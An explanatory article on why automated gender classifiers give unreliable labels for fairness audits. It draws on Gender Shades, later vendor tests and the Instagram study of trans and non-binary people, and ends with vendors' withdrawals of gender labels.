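# Why automated gender classifiers are unreliable for fairness audits

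## What gender classifiers do and how auditors use them

A gender classifier is software that assigns a gender label to a person based on a face, a name, a text or other data. Advertisers, security firms and fairness auditors use such software. A fairness audit measures whether a dataset or system represents or treats groups differently. An audit for gender has to distinguish women, men and non-binary people, whose gender identity is not exclusively man or woman. Often nobody has recorded people's gender, so the auditor uses a classifier to guess it.

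*Revealing the Hidden Patterns of News Photos* (2016) examines how many women appear in a very large collection of news photographs and how they look there. The pictures came without a record of anyone's gender, so the researchers used Microsoft's face-analysis service, which estimated the gender, age and smile intensity of each face. From these estimates, they found that the health section had more women than men and that women smiled more than men in all seven popular news outlets.

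The counts in an audit depend on the classifier's labels, which a reader of the results easily forgets. Strictly, "women smile more than men" is a statement about faces that Microsoft's software labelled female. If the software were more likely to label a smiling face female, part of the reported difference would come from the software. Film research has the same weakness. *Computational appraisal of gender representativeness in popular movies* (2020) detects faces in film frames, infers the gender of each and computes a "female face ratio" to measure women's presence on screen.

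Other researchers audit the gender classifiers themselves. Bahiru and Sinshaw (2025), in *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms*, examined five widely used datasets for gender classification, found that all of them underrepresent some combinations of age, race and gender, and built a more balanced one. An auditor of a classifier can find its errors by comparing its guesses with labels treated as correct. An auditor who uses a classifier to infer people's gender does so because such labels are missing, so wrong guesses enter the results unnoticed. At best, the auditor can check a sample.

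### Why gender data are missing

Most institutions that run audits lack complete demographic data, according to *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025). Some never collected it, some asked but people declined to answer, and some hold contradictory records.

Gender is one of the easier attributes to get, at least inside a company. Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2020), in *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, interviewed 38 practitioners from 26 organisations. Almost all the companies that collected their own data had users' gender and age, and often used them to look for bias. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, treats race as a "special" category of data, but not gender. By contrast, external consultants and firms that sell algorithms to other firms generally had very little access to sensitive data, and many had to give advice on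 data they never saw. The practitioners who did infer demographics mostly did so for content, to label skin tone in images or the gender of a text's author.

Even a company's own gender data needs careful interpretation. A product manager in social media described four gender options to Andrus and colleagues: male, female, custom and unknown. "Custom" does not mean non-binary, and "unknown" includes both people who refused to answer and people who just hadn't filled in the field.

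In some fields, the law forbids companies from asking people their sex. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* bars lenders from asking applicants, with exceptions. Lenders must ask when the loan is secured by the applicant's home, and any lender may ask as part of a test of its own compliance if it tells applicants that they need not answer. An auditor of mortgages may therefore have data on applicants' sex that an auditor of credit cards lacks.

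European law discourages organisations from collecting gender data more than it forbids them to. Under the GDPR's principle of data minimisation, an organisation may collect only the personal data its purpose requires. The EU's Court of Justice applied this to a French railway company that made customers choose "Monsieur" or "Madame" when they bought tickets online. As CJEU's *GDPR and rail transport* (2025) explains, the court found that personalising messages does not make a customer's title necessary for a transport contract. The case did not concern audits, but a company that stops asking for titles will lack that data if it later wants to run one. The two titles did not include non-binary customers in any case.

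US public data on transgender people (whose gender identity differs from the sex recorded at birth) and non-binary people are also shrinking. Under a January 2025 executive order (published on govinfo), federal agency forms that ask for sex "shall not request gender identity". Bouton and Redfield (2026), in *Removal of Sexual Orientation and Gender Identity from Federal Data Collections*, counted 338 federal data collections that dropped a gender identity question within a year. Auditors now have fewer sources for benchmarking how many non-binary people a sample should contain.

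When a program collects pictures from the web, nobody asks the people in them to state their gender. Most of them do not know their pictures were collected, and the auditor has no practical way to reach them.

### Faces, names, texts and questions about pictures

The best-known gender classifiers analyse faces. *Fairness Through Feedback* (Quaresmini and Zanotti, 2025) divides the process into four steps. The software first finds a face in the image and crops it. It then standardises size, alignment and lighting, and removes the neck and background. Next, it extracts features, usually from the positions of key points on the face. Finally, a classifier trained on labelled faces uses the features to assign a label, nearly always one of two. It is unclear which features affect the label most, but hairstyle appears to matter even in systems that are supposed to look only at the face.

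Amazon's Rekognition service is a typical commercial example. According to the AWS documentation page *public class Gender*, it returns either Male or Female, plus a confidence level from 0 to 100. AWS warns that the prediction concerns physical appearance in one image, that a male actor in a wig and earrings might be classified as female, and that the service should not be used to determine gender identity. It recommends the tool for aggregate statistics, such as the percentage of female users on a platform, which is close to what auditors want. According to Biometric Update's *Google responds to limitations of gender labels in facial analysis*, Google's image-labelling service stopped returning gender labels in 2020 and now returns "person". Google's reason was that appearance does not reveal a person's gender.

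Name-based tools look up a first name in a table of how many women and men have it. The tables come from sources such as the US government's list of baby names. Whether a name is masculine or feminine can depend on where it comes from. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (Dong and Wang, 2026) gives the example of "Juan", which is masculine in Spanish but is also the Latin spelling of a common feminine character in Chinese names.

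Text classifiers range from simple keyword lists to models that guess an author's gender from writing style. *Guilt by Association* (2026), a study of gender bias in language models, uses a keyword classifier, which searches a model's answer for gendered words and labels the answer male, female or neutral.

The newest option is a vision-language model, which answers written questions about pictures. The auditor asks whether the person in the picture is a woman or a man, and the model picks one. This requires no dedicated gender classifier, and the auditor can add a third category by rewording the question. Auditors can also ask text-only models similar questions about names. *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026) used two such models, alongside human raters, to guess gender from user names.

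### Gender identity, perceived gender and sex recorded at birth

A label from any of these tools could refer to gender identity, perceived gender or sex recorded at birth. Gender identity is a person's own sense of being a man, a woman or another gender, and the way to learn it is to ask. Perceived gender is the gender an observer assigns to the person from what the observer can see, hear or read. Sex recorded at birth is what others wrote down based on the newborn's body. All three match for most cisgender people, whose gender identity matches their recorded sex, which is why developers could treat them as the same thing for so long. They differ for a trans man whom strangers take for a woman, for a non-binary person whom everyone sees as either a man or a woman, and for a cisgender woman with short hair and no make-up whom the software labels male.

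A face classifier can at best measure perceived gender, and only the part of it that a face conveys. Dong and Wang point out that people watching a film also hear voices and notice clothes and forms of address. A vision-language model has more information because it processes the whole image, but it still measures perceived gender.

It is harder to say what name tables measure, because it depends on their source. A table built from birth records gives the recorded sex of *other* people with the same name. A table built from raters' judgements gives the gender people perceive from a written name, which may differ from the gender they perceive in person. For example, people may take a woman called Alex for a man on paper and for a woman when they meet her. A tool that merges both kinds of table measures neither recorded sex nor perceived gender.

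Text is the partial exception, because a person may have stated their gender in it. A tool that finds "I'm a non-binary illustrator" in a profile is reporting what the person wrote, while one that relies on writing style is still guessing.

So none of the tools that guess gender measure gender identity. How much this matters depends on the audit. Dong and Wang argue that a study of wage differences needs self-reported gender identity, whereas in a study of recruiters who look candidates up online, the gender the recruiter perceives drives the treatment. The problem is smaller still for AI-generated pictures, which show no real person and so have only a perceived gender. Whether auditors should infer the gender of real people at all is a separate dispute.

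### Counting correct and wrong labels

Most classifiers compute a predicted probability for each category, then report a single category, called the hard label. In a sample response in AWS's *detect-faces*, Rekognition returns the hard label "Male" with a confidence of 99.57. Auditors usually keep the label and drop the number, which loses information. Suppose ten faces each get a predicted probability of 0.6 for "woman". Counting the hard labels gives ten women, while adding the probabilities gives six. Six is the better estimate if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 60 of every 100 people given a probability of 0.6 are women.

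To check the labels, an auditor compares them with the genders people report for themselves, using a table called a confusion matrix. Here is an invented one for 100 people and a tool with two labels.

| Self-reported gender | Labelled "man" | Labelled "woman" | No label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 77 | 2 | 1 | 80 |
| Women | 4 | 12 | 2 | 18 |
| Non-binary people | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 82 | 15 | 3 | 100 |

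Coverage is the share of cases to which the tool gives a usable label, here 97%. Accuracy is the share of those labels that are correct, here 92% (89 of 97). Recall is the share of a group's members whom the classifier puts in that group. It is 96% for men (77 of 80) and 67% for women (12 of 18). It is zero for non-binary people and would stay zero even if the tool improved, because the tool has no label for them. Precision is the share of people with a given label who belong to that group. It is 94% for "man" (77 of 82) and 80% for "woman" (12 of 15).

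The accuracy figure is high because four fifths of the sample are men, and the tool labels men well. The two non-binary people barely affect it, since a tool that mislabelled both of them but labelled everyone else correctly would still reach 98%. Excluding people the tool didn't label can also inflate its results. Without the two unlabelled women, recall for women rises from 67% to 75%. An auditor who counted labels would find 15 women among 97 labelled people, whereas 18 of the 100 people in the sample say they are women. An error like that carries over into any disparity the auditor then measures.

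The same thing happens with real tools. *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* relies on genderComputer, a tool that infers gender from names. The researchers compared it with human judgements on 440 user names, 80% of them male, 10% female and 10% unknown. They took its 84% accuracy as support for its reliability, but a program that answered "male" every time would have scored roughly 80%. The human raters disagreed with 18 of the 44 names that genderComputer labelled female, so its precision for "female" was 59%. The researchers then reviewed those 18 by hand and agreed with the tool on nine, which raised its precision to 80%. Coverage was also uneven, as the raters assigned a gender to 17 names that the tool had left unlabelled, 14 male and 3 female. The test compared the tool only with other people's judgements of the names, so it doesn't show how the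 users would describe themselves.

*Guilt by Association* reports a much lower error rate for its keyword classifier. A language model checked 18,240 labelled answers and found 57 errors, or 0.31%. All 57 were gendered answers labelled as neutral, because the keyword lists lacked plurals such as "women". If most answers are neutral, the errors make up a larger share of the gendered answers, which are the ones a study of gender bias is about.

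Sometimes the check is too small to show how accurate the labels are for the smaller group. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), an audit of image generators, used an open-source face tool called DeepFace to label 8,100 generated pictures "Man" or "Woman". One of the researchers reviewed 50 of the labels and agreed with 48. With a sample of that size, the true agreement rate could lie anywhere between about 87% and 99%. If the sample resembled the headline result, in which 76.4% of pictures were labelled male, it held only a dozen or so pictures labelled "Woman". The researchers concede that the check is weak, but argue that only an implausibly large and one-sided error could turn an even split into 76.4%. That argument is persuasive for the headline result but less so for single occupations, because in 16 of the 80 combinations of occupation and open-source model, the result was within sampling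 error of an even split even before allowing for wrong labels.

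## Gender Shades: error rates by skin type and gender

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) split the results of three commercial face classifiers by gender and skin type together, and showed that a classifier can be accurate overall and still fail one group badly. Earlier tests had mostly split results by gender alone. In 2015 the US standards agency NIST found that nine classifiers were 1.8 to 12.5 percentage points less accurate for women than for men. But NIST used country of origin as a stand-in for ethnicity, and none of its ten locations was in Africa or the Caribbean.

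### The photographs and their labels

Existing test collections included too few darker-skinned women to assess how well classifiers worked on them. In IJB-A, a US government benchmark, darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of the people. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose countries with many women in parliament and with populations towards the lighter or darker end of the range of skin colours. Women made up 44.6% of the new collection, and darker-skinned women made up 21.3%.

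A dermatologist gave each face a type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to assess skin cancer risk. The scale runs from I (lightest) to VI (darkest), and Buolamwini and Gebru called types I to III "lighter" and types IV to VI "darker". They used two broad groups partly because a type judged from a photograph can easily be off by one. They preferred skin type to race because racial categories differ between countries and skin colour varies widely within each category.

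Three annotators, including Buolamwini and Gebru, labelled each politician female or male from the name, title (such as Mr or Ms) and photograph, without anyone asking the politicians their gender. An "error" in this study is therefore a disagreement between the software and people who had more information than the software. The labels are probably right for nearly all the politicians. But with only two categories, the annotators would have mislabelled any non-binary politician, and the study has no separate results for transgender people.

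### Error rates in 2017

In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru ran the portraits through classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The table gives the percentage of people each classifier mislabelled.

| Classifier | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
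| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

All three classifiers did worst on darker-skinned women, and IBM's labelled 34.7% of them as men. None mislabelled more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Darker-skinned women were about a fifth of the sample but accounted for 61% to 72% of the errors. Microsoft's classifier mislabelled one in five darker-skinned women, which a customer could not have told from its overall accuracy of 93.7%.

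The original table swaps the labels for precision and recall. The row labelled "positive predictive value" (precision) contains recall, which is 100% minus the error rate, and the row labelled "true positive rate" (recall) contains precision. Microsoft's figures in the first of these rows are 89.3% for women and 97.4% for men. Weighting them by the numbers of women and men gives the tool's overall accuracy, as it should for recall.

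### What these errors do to a count of women

Suppose an auditor uses the 2017 version of Face++ to compare the share of women among darker-skinned and lighter-skinned people in a collection of pictures, and its error rates are the same as on the Gender Shades portraits. The collection contains 1,000 women and 1,000 men from each skin group, so the correct share is 50% for both.

| | Darker-skinned people | Lighter-skinned people |
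|---|---|---|
| Women labelled "woman" | 655 | 940 |
| Men labelled "woman" | 7 | 8 |
| All labelled "woman" | 662 | 948 |
| Reported share of women | 33.1% | 47.4% |

The auditor would report a 14-point gap in a collection that has none, and might then blame whoever assembled it for leaving out darker-skinned women.

IBM's classifier made more mistakes than Face++ in both darker-skinned groups, yet it would distort this count less. It would label about 39% of the darker-skinned people as women, because it also labelled 12% of darker-skinned men as women, which partly offsets the women it labelled as men. This helps only with totals, and if the auditor then compared how women and men look in the pictures, more of the people labelled "woman" would be men than with Face++.

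### Later tests

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test on the same portraits in August 2018. Microsoft, IBM and Face++ had all released new versions by then, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The gap between the best and worst subgroup was now 1.5 points for Microsoft and 3.6 for Face++, but still 16.7 for IBM. Tools from Amazon and a smaller firm, Kairos, which the first test had not covered, did much worse, mislabelling 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women respectively.

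IBM reported a much lower error rate for darker-skinned women with its new version, 3.5% on its own replica of the portraits, but it counted only labels with a confidence above 99%. Raji and Buolamwini retested the new version and found an error rate of 17.0% for the same group. In the 2017 test, IBM's confidence scores were lowest for darker-skinned women, so an auditor who applied such a cut-off would probably exclude more of them than of any other group.

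*Breaking the Global North Stereotype* (Jaiswal, Ganai and colleagues, 2024) is the largest recent test on photographs of real people, and it covers newer versions of some of the same tools. It used portraits of 6,579 cricketers from eight countries. It compared regions instead of measuring skin type, so the groups also differ in face shape, styling and perhaps photography. Its Global North group includes South Africa, and its Global South group consists of India, Pakistan, Bangladesh and the West Indies. Every tool labelled at least 97% of men correctly in both regions, but accuracy was much lower for women.

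| Tool | Global North women | Global South women |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 96.3 | 88.4 |
| Amazon | 95.4 | 82.1 |
| Face++ | 89.7 | 61.3 |
| DeepFace (open source) | 76.0 | 26.3 |
| Libfaceid (open source) | 30.3 | 15.2 |

With equal numbers of women and men from the Global South, Amazon's tool would report 42% women and DeepFace 13%.

Researchers still use DeepFace in audits, including *Newer Is Not Fairer*. If the images in that audit were evenly split between men and women, DeepFace would have to label just over half of the women as men, and hardly any men as women, to produce the reported 76.4% men. It did worse than that on the portraits of Global South cricketers. The audit's main result is still probably right, because DeepFace does well on many generated faces, as the audit's own small check suggested.

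Tests from 2026 support the same conclusion. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) tested three classifiers on generated images of groups of people, using prompts that specified their race and gender. DeepFace matched the prompt's gender for 92.7% of faces. FairFace, trained on a racially balanced set of photographs, scored 99.7%, and CLIP, a general model that matches pictures with text, scored 99.9%. On real faces from a standard research database, *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) reports gender accuracy of 97.0% for FairFace, 86.7% for InsightFace, another open-source tool, and 81.5% for DeepFace.

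Those are overall figures, and the old pattern returns when researchers break them down by race and gender. Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, tested classifiers on generated faces of Asian, Black and White women and men. InsightFace and DeepFace did worst on Black women, and in one set of images DeepFace labelled only 32.5% of them correctly. FairFace labelled at least 95.5% of each group of women correctly. Doh and colleagues counted a label as correct if it matched the prompt, so some of the errors may have occurred because the image generator failed to produce faces that looked like women.

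They also found more errors for women's faces generated with negative words such as "unhappy" or "unintelligent". Such errors could account for part of the finding that women smile more than men in news photographs.

General-purpose models that can interpret images seem to have smaller accuracy gaps, at least between women and men. Elobaid (2026), in *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash and three smaller models to guess gender from images in two datasets, each with 120 women and 120 men. On the first dataset, the models were 95.4% to 98.8% accurate, and three of the four did 3 to 5 points worse on women. Gemini mislabelled seven women and one man, too few errors to be sure the difference is real. On the second dataset, Gemini did slightly better on women, while the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-4 fell from 95.4% to 48.8%, no better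 than chance. Elobaid reports results by gender but not by skin type, so the study can't show whether darker-skinned women still have the highest error rates.

### Why darker-skinned women?

Differences between the countries' photographs cannot fully explain the higher error rates for darker-skinned women. The European portraits tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose than the African ones, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, where the portraits were of good quality and included both skin groups. Microsoft's tool mislabelled 23.8% of the darker-skinned women there and nobody else. Face++ mislabelled 36.0% of these women and IBM 33.1%. The South African sample had only about 27 lighter-skinned women, so Microsoft's true error rate for them could be as high as roughly 10%, but that would still leave a wide gap.

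Cameras may still contribute, because their default settings often expose lighter skin better than darker skin. A darker face can lose detail even when the same photographer takes every picture. But the classifiers improved rapidly on the same portraits between 2017 and 2018, which shows that this problem could be overcome.

The most common explanation for the differences in error rates is training data. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that darker skin might be correlated with face shapes, or ways of presenting as a woman or a man, that were rare in the pictures the companies trained on. Skin colour would then be a marker for the problem and not its whole cause. The companies did not disclose their training data. IBM and Microsoft later stressed broader data when they announced improvements, but outsiders could not check how much of the gain came from it.

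Jaiswal and colleagues retrained DeepFace, an open-source tool whose original training sets consisted mostly of White people. They added 16 portraits, one woman and one man from each of the eight countries. On a separate test set, accuracy rose from 30% to 89% for Global South women and fell from 100% to 91% for Global South men. It rose 30 points for Global North women and fell 14 points for Global North men. With so few new portraits, the retraining more likely reduced a bias toward the label "man" than taught DeepFace much about the variety of women's faces. That would also explain why accuracy fell for men.

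Large face datasets still contain few people with dark skin. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) examined widely used datasets, including FairFace, and found that none had a substantial share of faces in the five darkest tones of a ten-point scale. The researchers estimated skin tone with their own classifier, so these labels are predictions too. Yet the FairFace classifier did well on the generated faces of Black women in Doh and colleagues' test. Either a classifier can work on Black women without many of the darkest tones in its training data, or the generated faces included few of those tones.

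### Blurred and noisy images

The parliamentarians' photos were official portraits taken in reasonable light. Web pictures are often small, compressed, blurred or dim, and Buolamwini and Gebru expected error rates to be higher on less controlled images. Dooley, Goldstein and Dickerson (2021), in *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection*, measured the effect of poor image quality. They took stills from videos of people who had stated their own gender and degraded each one in 15 ways, at five levels of severity. They excluded people who gave no gender or one other than male or female, because Amazon's tool has only those two labels.

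In May 2021, Amazon's tool misgendered people in 9.1% of clean images and 21.6% of degraded ones. The error rate depended heavily on the type of damage. It was 61% with zoom blur, which imitates a camera moving quickly towards its subject, and 32% with random noise, while two kinds of distortion made no significant difference. Some of these errors may be missed faces rather than wrong labels, because zoom blur also changed the number of faces the software found in 43% of images. The distinction matters for an audit because missed faces reduce coverage, while wrong labels move people from one group to another.

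Poor image quality can also worsen a classifier's undercount of women or turn it into an overcount. When Jaiswal and colleagues added coloured noise to the cricketers' portraits, Amazon's accuracy for Global South women fell from 82% to 72%, so it would undercount them more. Face++'s accuracy fell from 99% to 60% for Global North men, but only from 90% to 85% for women from the same countries. Given equal numbers of these men and women, Face++ would report 45% women in the clean portraits and 63% in the noisy ones. Correcting a count of web pictures with error rates from clean portraits could therefore make the count less accurate.

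## Commercial face classifiers tested on transgender and non-binary people

*Gender Shades* and most later tests relied on gender labels assigned by someone other than the people photographed. In *How Computers See Gender* (2019), Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker used photographs of people who had described their own gender. They studied the documentation and demos of ten commercial services, then ran 2,450 Instagram photographs through some of them. The gender classifiers mislabelled people in photographs tagged #transman about twelve times as often as those in photographs tagged #man, and had no correct label for non-binary people.

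### Ten services, two categories

Eight of the ten services classified gender: Amazon, Baseapp, Betaface, Clarifai, Face++, IBM, Kairos and Microsoft. All eight sorted faces into two categories. Seven labeled them "male" and "female", or M and F, which are words for sex, even where the company called the attribute "gender". Clarifai called its two categories "masculine" and "feminine" and the attribute "gender appearance", which is a more accurate name because the software uses only a person's looks.

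Google and the Bulgarian company Imagga had no gender classifier, but Google offered image labelling, which returns words for what it detects in a picture. These can include gendered words such as "woman" or "boy" alongside words for clothes and objects.

### The Instagram photographs

Scheuerman and colleagues asked seven queer, trans or non-binary acquaintances which words people use for their gender. From the answers they picked seven hashtags that were common on Instagram and reasonably clear in meaning: #man, #woman, #transman, #transwoman, #nonbinary, #genderqueer and #agender. Agender people have no gender, and "genderqueer" is a broad term for people who are not simply men or women.

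The researchers collected 350 photographs for each hashtag from recent posts, because Instagram's top posts favour celebrities and influencers. They kept only clear, unfiltered pictures with a single face, at least three quarters of it visible. They tested four gender classifiers, from Amazon, Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft, plus Google's image labelling. They excluded Face++ because the company reserved the right to use customers' pictures for its own research.

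For the two-category classifiers, the researchers counted "male" as correct for #man and #transman, and "female" as correct for #woman and #transwoman. The table shows recall as a percentage.

| Classifier | #man | #transman | #woman | #transwoman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 95.4 | 61.7 | 99.4 | 90.6 |
| Clarifai | 98.3 | 76.0 | 95.1 | 77.4 |
| IBM | 97.4 | 71.4 | 98.6 | 94.3 |
| Microsoft | 99.4 | 72.8 | 100.0 | 87.1 |
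| Average | 97.6 | 70.5 | 98.3 | 87.3 |

Every classifier did worse on photographs tagged #transwoman than on those tagged #woman, and much worse on #transman than on #man. The smallest of these gaps was IBM's 4.3 percentage points between #woman and #transwoman. With 350 photographs per group, even that gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

Amazon and Clarifai were about equally accurate but differed in whom they misgendered. Out of 1,400 photographs, Amazon labelled 1,215 correctly and Clarifai 1,214. On the 700 photographs of trans people, they made 167 and 163 errors respectively. Amazon labelled 134 trans men female and 33 trans women male, while Clarifai labelled 84 trans men female and 79 trans women male. An audit using Amazon's labels would therefore count 64% of these 700 people as women, and one using Clarifai's would count 51%, where the correct figure is 50%. Clarifai's figure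 is close because its errors nearly cancel, although it misgendered almost a quarter of the people.

Microsoft's *What's new in Azure Face*, a change log for developers, records a significant improvement to the gender attribute in May 2018. The version that Scheuerman and colleagues tested in their 2019 study presumably included this improvement. That version made no errors on #woman and two on #man, but still labelled 95 of the 350 trans men female.

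Scheuerman and colleagues suspect that the training data caused these errors. If the companies trained on few or no trans people, and on a narrower range of looks for "male" than for "female", the classifiers would tend to label anyone outside the male range female. The results in the table fit this explanation, especially Amazon's row. This explanation remains a guess because outsiders could not inspect the training data.

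### Why recall for non-binary people is zero

Scheuerman and colleagues report a recall of 0% for every classifier on #nonbinary, #genderqueer and #agender. They did not have to measure this, because the classifiers can output only "male" or "female". Journalists at Jezebel separately ran photographs of openly non-binary people through Amazon's Rekognition, which misgendered all of them for the same reason.

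The figure also omits how the classifiers labelled non-binary people, which an auditor would want to know. Each non-binary person is counted as a man or a woman, so a tool that labels most of them female inflates the number of women, and one that splits them evenly adds to both counts. Scheuerman and colleagues do not report this split for the 1,050 photographs under these three hashtags, but they do describe individual cases. All the classifiers gave the label "female" to a genderqueer person whose caption asked people not to use "girl" or "she". Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft classified an agender person in a T-shirt reading "not cis" as male, while Amazon classified the same person as female.

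Because of cases like the second, two auditors who use different vendors on the same pictures can report different numbers of women, and neither number is more correct for the people pictured.

### What the output does not reveal

Confidence scores are not a reliable way to identify faces that fit neither category. Three of the eight gender classifiers in the survey, including Microsoft's, returned no score. In the other five, the score for the chosen label never fell below 0.5, because the scores for the two categories add up to one and the larger is always at least a half. Kairos returned both scores, for example 0.99999 for male and 0.00001 for female.

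Such a score measures how much better one category fits than the other, not whether either fits. Clarifai's software once labelled a young woman standing next to a statue "female", with scores of 0.500002 for "female" and 0.49997 for "male". An auditor who kept the scores would know that they were nearly equal, but not whether the cause was the statue, the lighting or the woman's appearance.

The US think tank ITIF (2019), criticising a different test of facial analysis software, objected that researchers exaggerate the problem when they count every top label and ignore its confidence score. The objection also applies to the Instagram test, which counted top labels too. Some of the errors on trans men may have had low scores, and a cut-off would have removed those. High-scoring errors would have remained. Clarifai, for example, gave a wrong label, with a score of 0.951, to a woman with a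 ponytail and a leather jacket. Scheuerman and colleagues do not report recall at different cut-offs, so the size of the effect is unknown. For non-binary people, a cut-off can at best replace a wrong label with no label, which reduces coverage.

Comparing vendors can reveal doubtful labels that an auditor using only one would miss. IBM's classifier labelled a photograph of a man in drag female, and Microsoft's labelled it male. Amazon's software labelled a shirtless trans man with surgery scars on his chest female, while the other three services labelled him male. Vendors can also agree on a wrong label. All the services labelled another trans man female, and classifiers limited to male and female are wrong about a non-binary person even when they agree.

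The free-form image labels often contradicted the gender label from the same company. Amazon's gender classifier labelled one picture "female" with a score of 0.992, but its image labelling gave the same word only 0.612. Clarifai's labels for the young woman by the statue included "boy" at 0.91 and "girl" at 0.904, as well as "child" and "adult". Image labelling can produce contradictory labels because it makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each word, whereas a gender classifier selects one gender. Scheuerman and colleagues conclude that the companies developed the two functions independently.

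The researchers then read the image labels for 100 photographs per hashtag. Microsoft's gender classifier correctly labelled a muscular trans man male, but Microsoft's image labelling gave him both "man" and "woman". A woman in a low-cut red dress received the labels "woman", "girl", "lady" and "man". An auditor who measured representation by searching for these words would count each person once as a man and once as a woman.

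The software also often used specifically feminine labels such as "actress" and "starlet", while the only comparable masculine labels that the researchers found were IBM's "muscle man" and "male person". An auditor who counted gendered words instead of people would therefore tend to overcount women. The labels stayed within the same two categories, with some for men and boys but none for trans men.

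### How far to trust the figures

A hashtag is better evidence of gender identity than a stranger's judgement, but weaker than an answer to a direct question. People add hashtags to reach viewers, and #man was on more than 36 million posts. Nobody asked the posters whether the tag described the person in the picture at the time it was taken.

The groups also overlap. Many posts carried two or more of the seven hashtags. A trans man may write only #man, so the #man photographs probably include some trans men, whom the classifiers are more likely to misclassify. That would lower recall for #man and make the gap between #man and #transman look smaller than it is. Some people who use #transman or #transwoman are also non-binary. The test counts "male" as correct for every #transman photograph, which overstates the software's accuracy when the person does not consider themself a man.

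The study compares the classifiers' labels only with how people describe their own gender. Some of the trans men may have looked like women to most strangers, perhaps because they had only recently begun to transition. A female label would be wrong about their gender identity but would match how strangers perceived them. Scheuerman and colleagues did not ask strangers to label the same photographs, so the number of such errors is unknown. Some errors are clearly of a different kind, as when Microsoft's classifier labelled a trans man with a beard female, which few onlookers would have done.

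Part of the 29.5% error rate for trans men may be harmless in an audit of how viewers see the people in a collection of pictures, but all of it matters if the audit is counting the men and women in the collection.

The Instagram test used single, clear, unobstructed faces, which these classifiers handle best. Damaged images sharply raised error rates when Dooley and colleagues tested Amazon's tool, so recall is probably lower on ordinary web pictures of trans people. The researchers behind the Instagram test did not record skin colour, so their results cannot show whether darker-skinned trans women are misclassified more often than either *Gender Shades* or the Instagram test alone would suggest.

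The published numbers contain some small errors. The table of results lists only 100 #woman photographs for Microsoft, all labelled correctly, although there should be 350. Either the entry is a typing error or Microsoft's 100% is based on fewer photographs. This makes little difference to the average for #woman, which would fall from 98.3% to 97.0% if Microsoft's true recall were 95%. The text also lists Microsoft as the best classifier on trans men, with 72.8%, but the table shows Clarifai ahead with 76.0%. The gap between the best and worst vendors on this group is therefore 14.3 points, not 11.1. Clarifai's lead over Microsoft is only 11 photographs, too few to rank the two with confidence.

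The main result holds despite these problems. Mislabelled photos would have to be far more common under #transman than under #man to produce a 27-point gap, and four separately built classifiers all show a large gap.

### What the vendors did next

Within months of the study's publication, Google removed labels such as "man" and "woman" from its image-labelling service. The change took effect on 19 February 2020, according to Google Cloud's *Vision release notes*. Google's announcement does not mention the study and cites the company's own principle against creating or reinforcing unfair bias. As of August 2026, the release notes showed no return of the labels.

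IBM left the market for reasons that had little to do with trans people. Axios' *IBM is exiting the face recognition business* (2020) reported that IBM's chief executive had written to members of the US Congress to say that the company no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition or analysis software, and opposed its use for mass surveillance and racial profiling. According to *Classes*, an IBM page for software developers, customers could not set up Visual Recognition, the service in the Instagram test, after 7 January 2021, and IBM scheduled the deletion of the remaining copies for 1 December 2021.

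Microsoft followed in June 2022, announcing in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* that it would retire the functions that inferred gender, age, emotion, smiles, facial hair, hair and make-up. New customers lost access at once, and existing ones had until 30 June 2023. Microsoft said the predictions could be misused in ways that expose people to stereotyping, discrimination or unfair denial of services. It kept the technology for applications for people with disabilities, such as its Seeing AI app.

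Microsoft has since relaxed the policy for some attributes, but not for gender. As of May 2026, its *Face detection, attributes, and input data* lists gender and emotion as "retired". It lists age, smile, facial hair, hair and make-up as "limited", which means customers with a responsible use can ask for them.

These withdrawals stop auditors from misusing the tools in future, but they also make old audits harder to check. The 2016 study of news photographs took its gender labels from Microsoft's classifier, and researchers can no longer simply run a test set through it to measure how often it mislabelled smiling men or trans women.

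Amazon's Rekognition still included gender labels in its output in September 2026, according to AWS's technical reference, *FaceDetail*. Instead of removing the labels, Amazon advises users in AWS's *Gender* to use them for aggregate statistics and not for decisions that affect someone's rights, privacy or access to services. As Biometric Update reported in 2020, Scheuerman objected that Amazon cannot make customers follow this advice, and that the aggregate statistics would themselves miscount trans people and leave out non-binary people.

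A rough calculation shows that both sides have a point. It assumes a platform with 10,000 users: 4,900 cisgender men, 4,900 cisgender women, 50 trans men, 50 trans women and 100 non-binary people. It uses Amazon's error rates from the Instagram test and treats the #man and #woman photographs as showing cisgender people. The classifier would label between 5,160 and 5,260 users female, depending on how it split the non-binary people. An audit would report 51.6% to 52.6% women instead of the correct 49.5%. Most of the excess comes from 224 cisgender men labeled female. Trans and non-binary people are too few to change the total much, so Amazon's advice is defensible for a rough percentage of women. But the audit would count no non-binary users, although the platform has 100, and it could not show whether the platform treats trans users worse than others, because no label identifies trans users.

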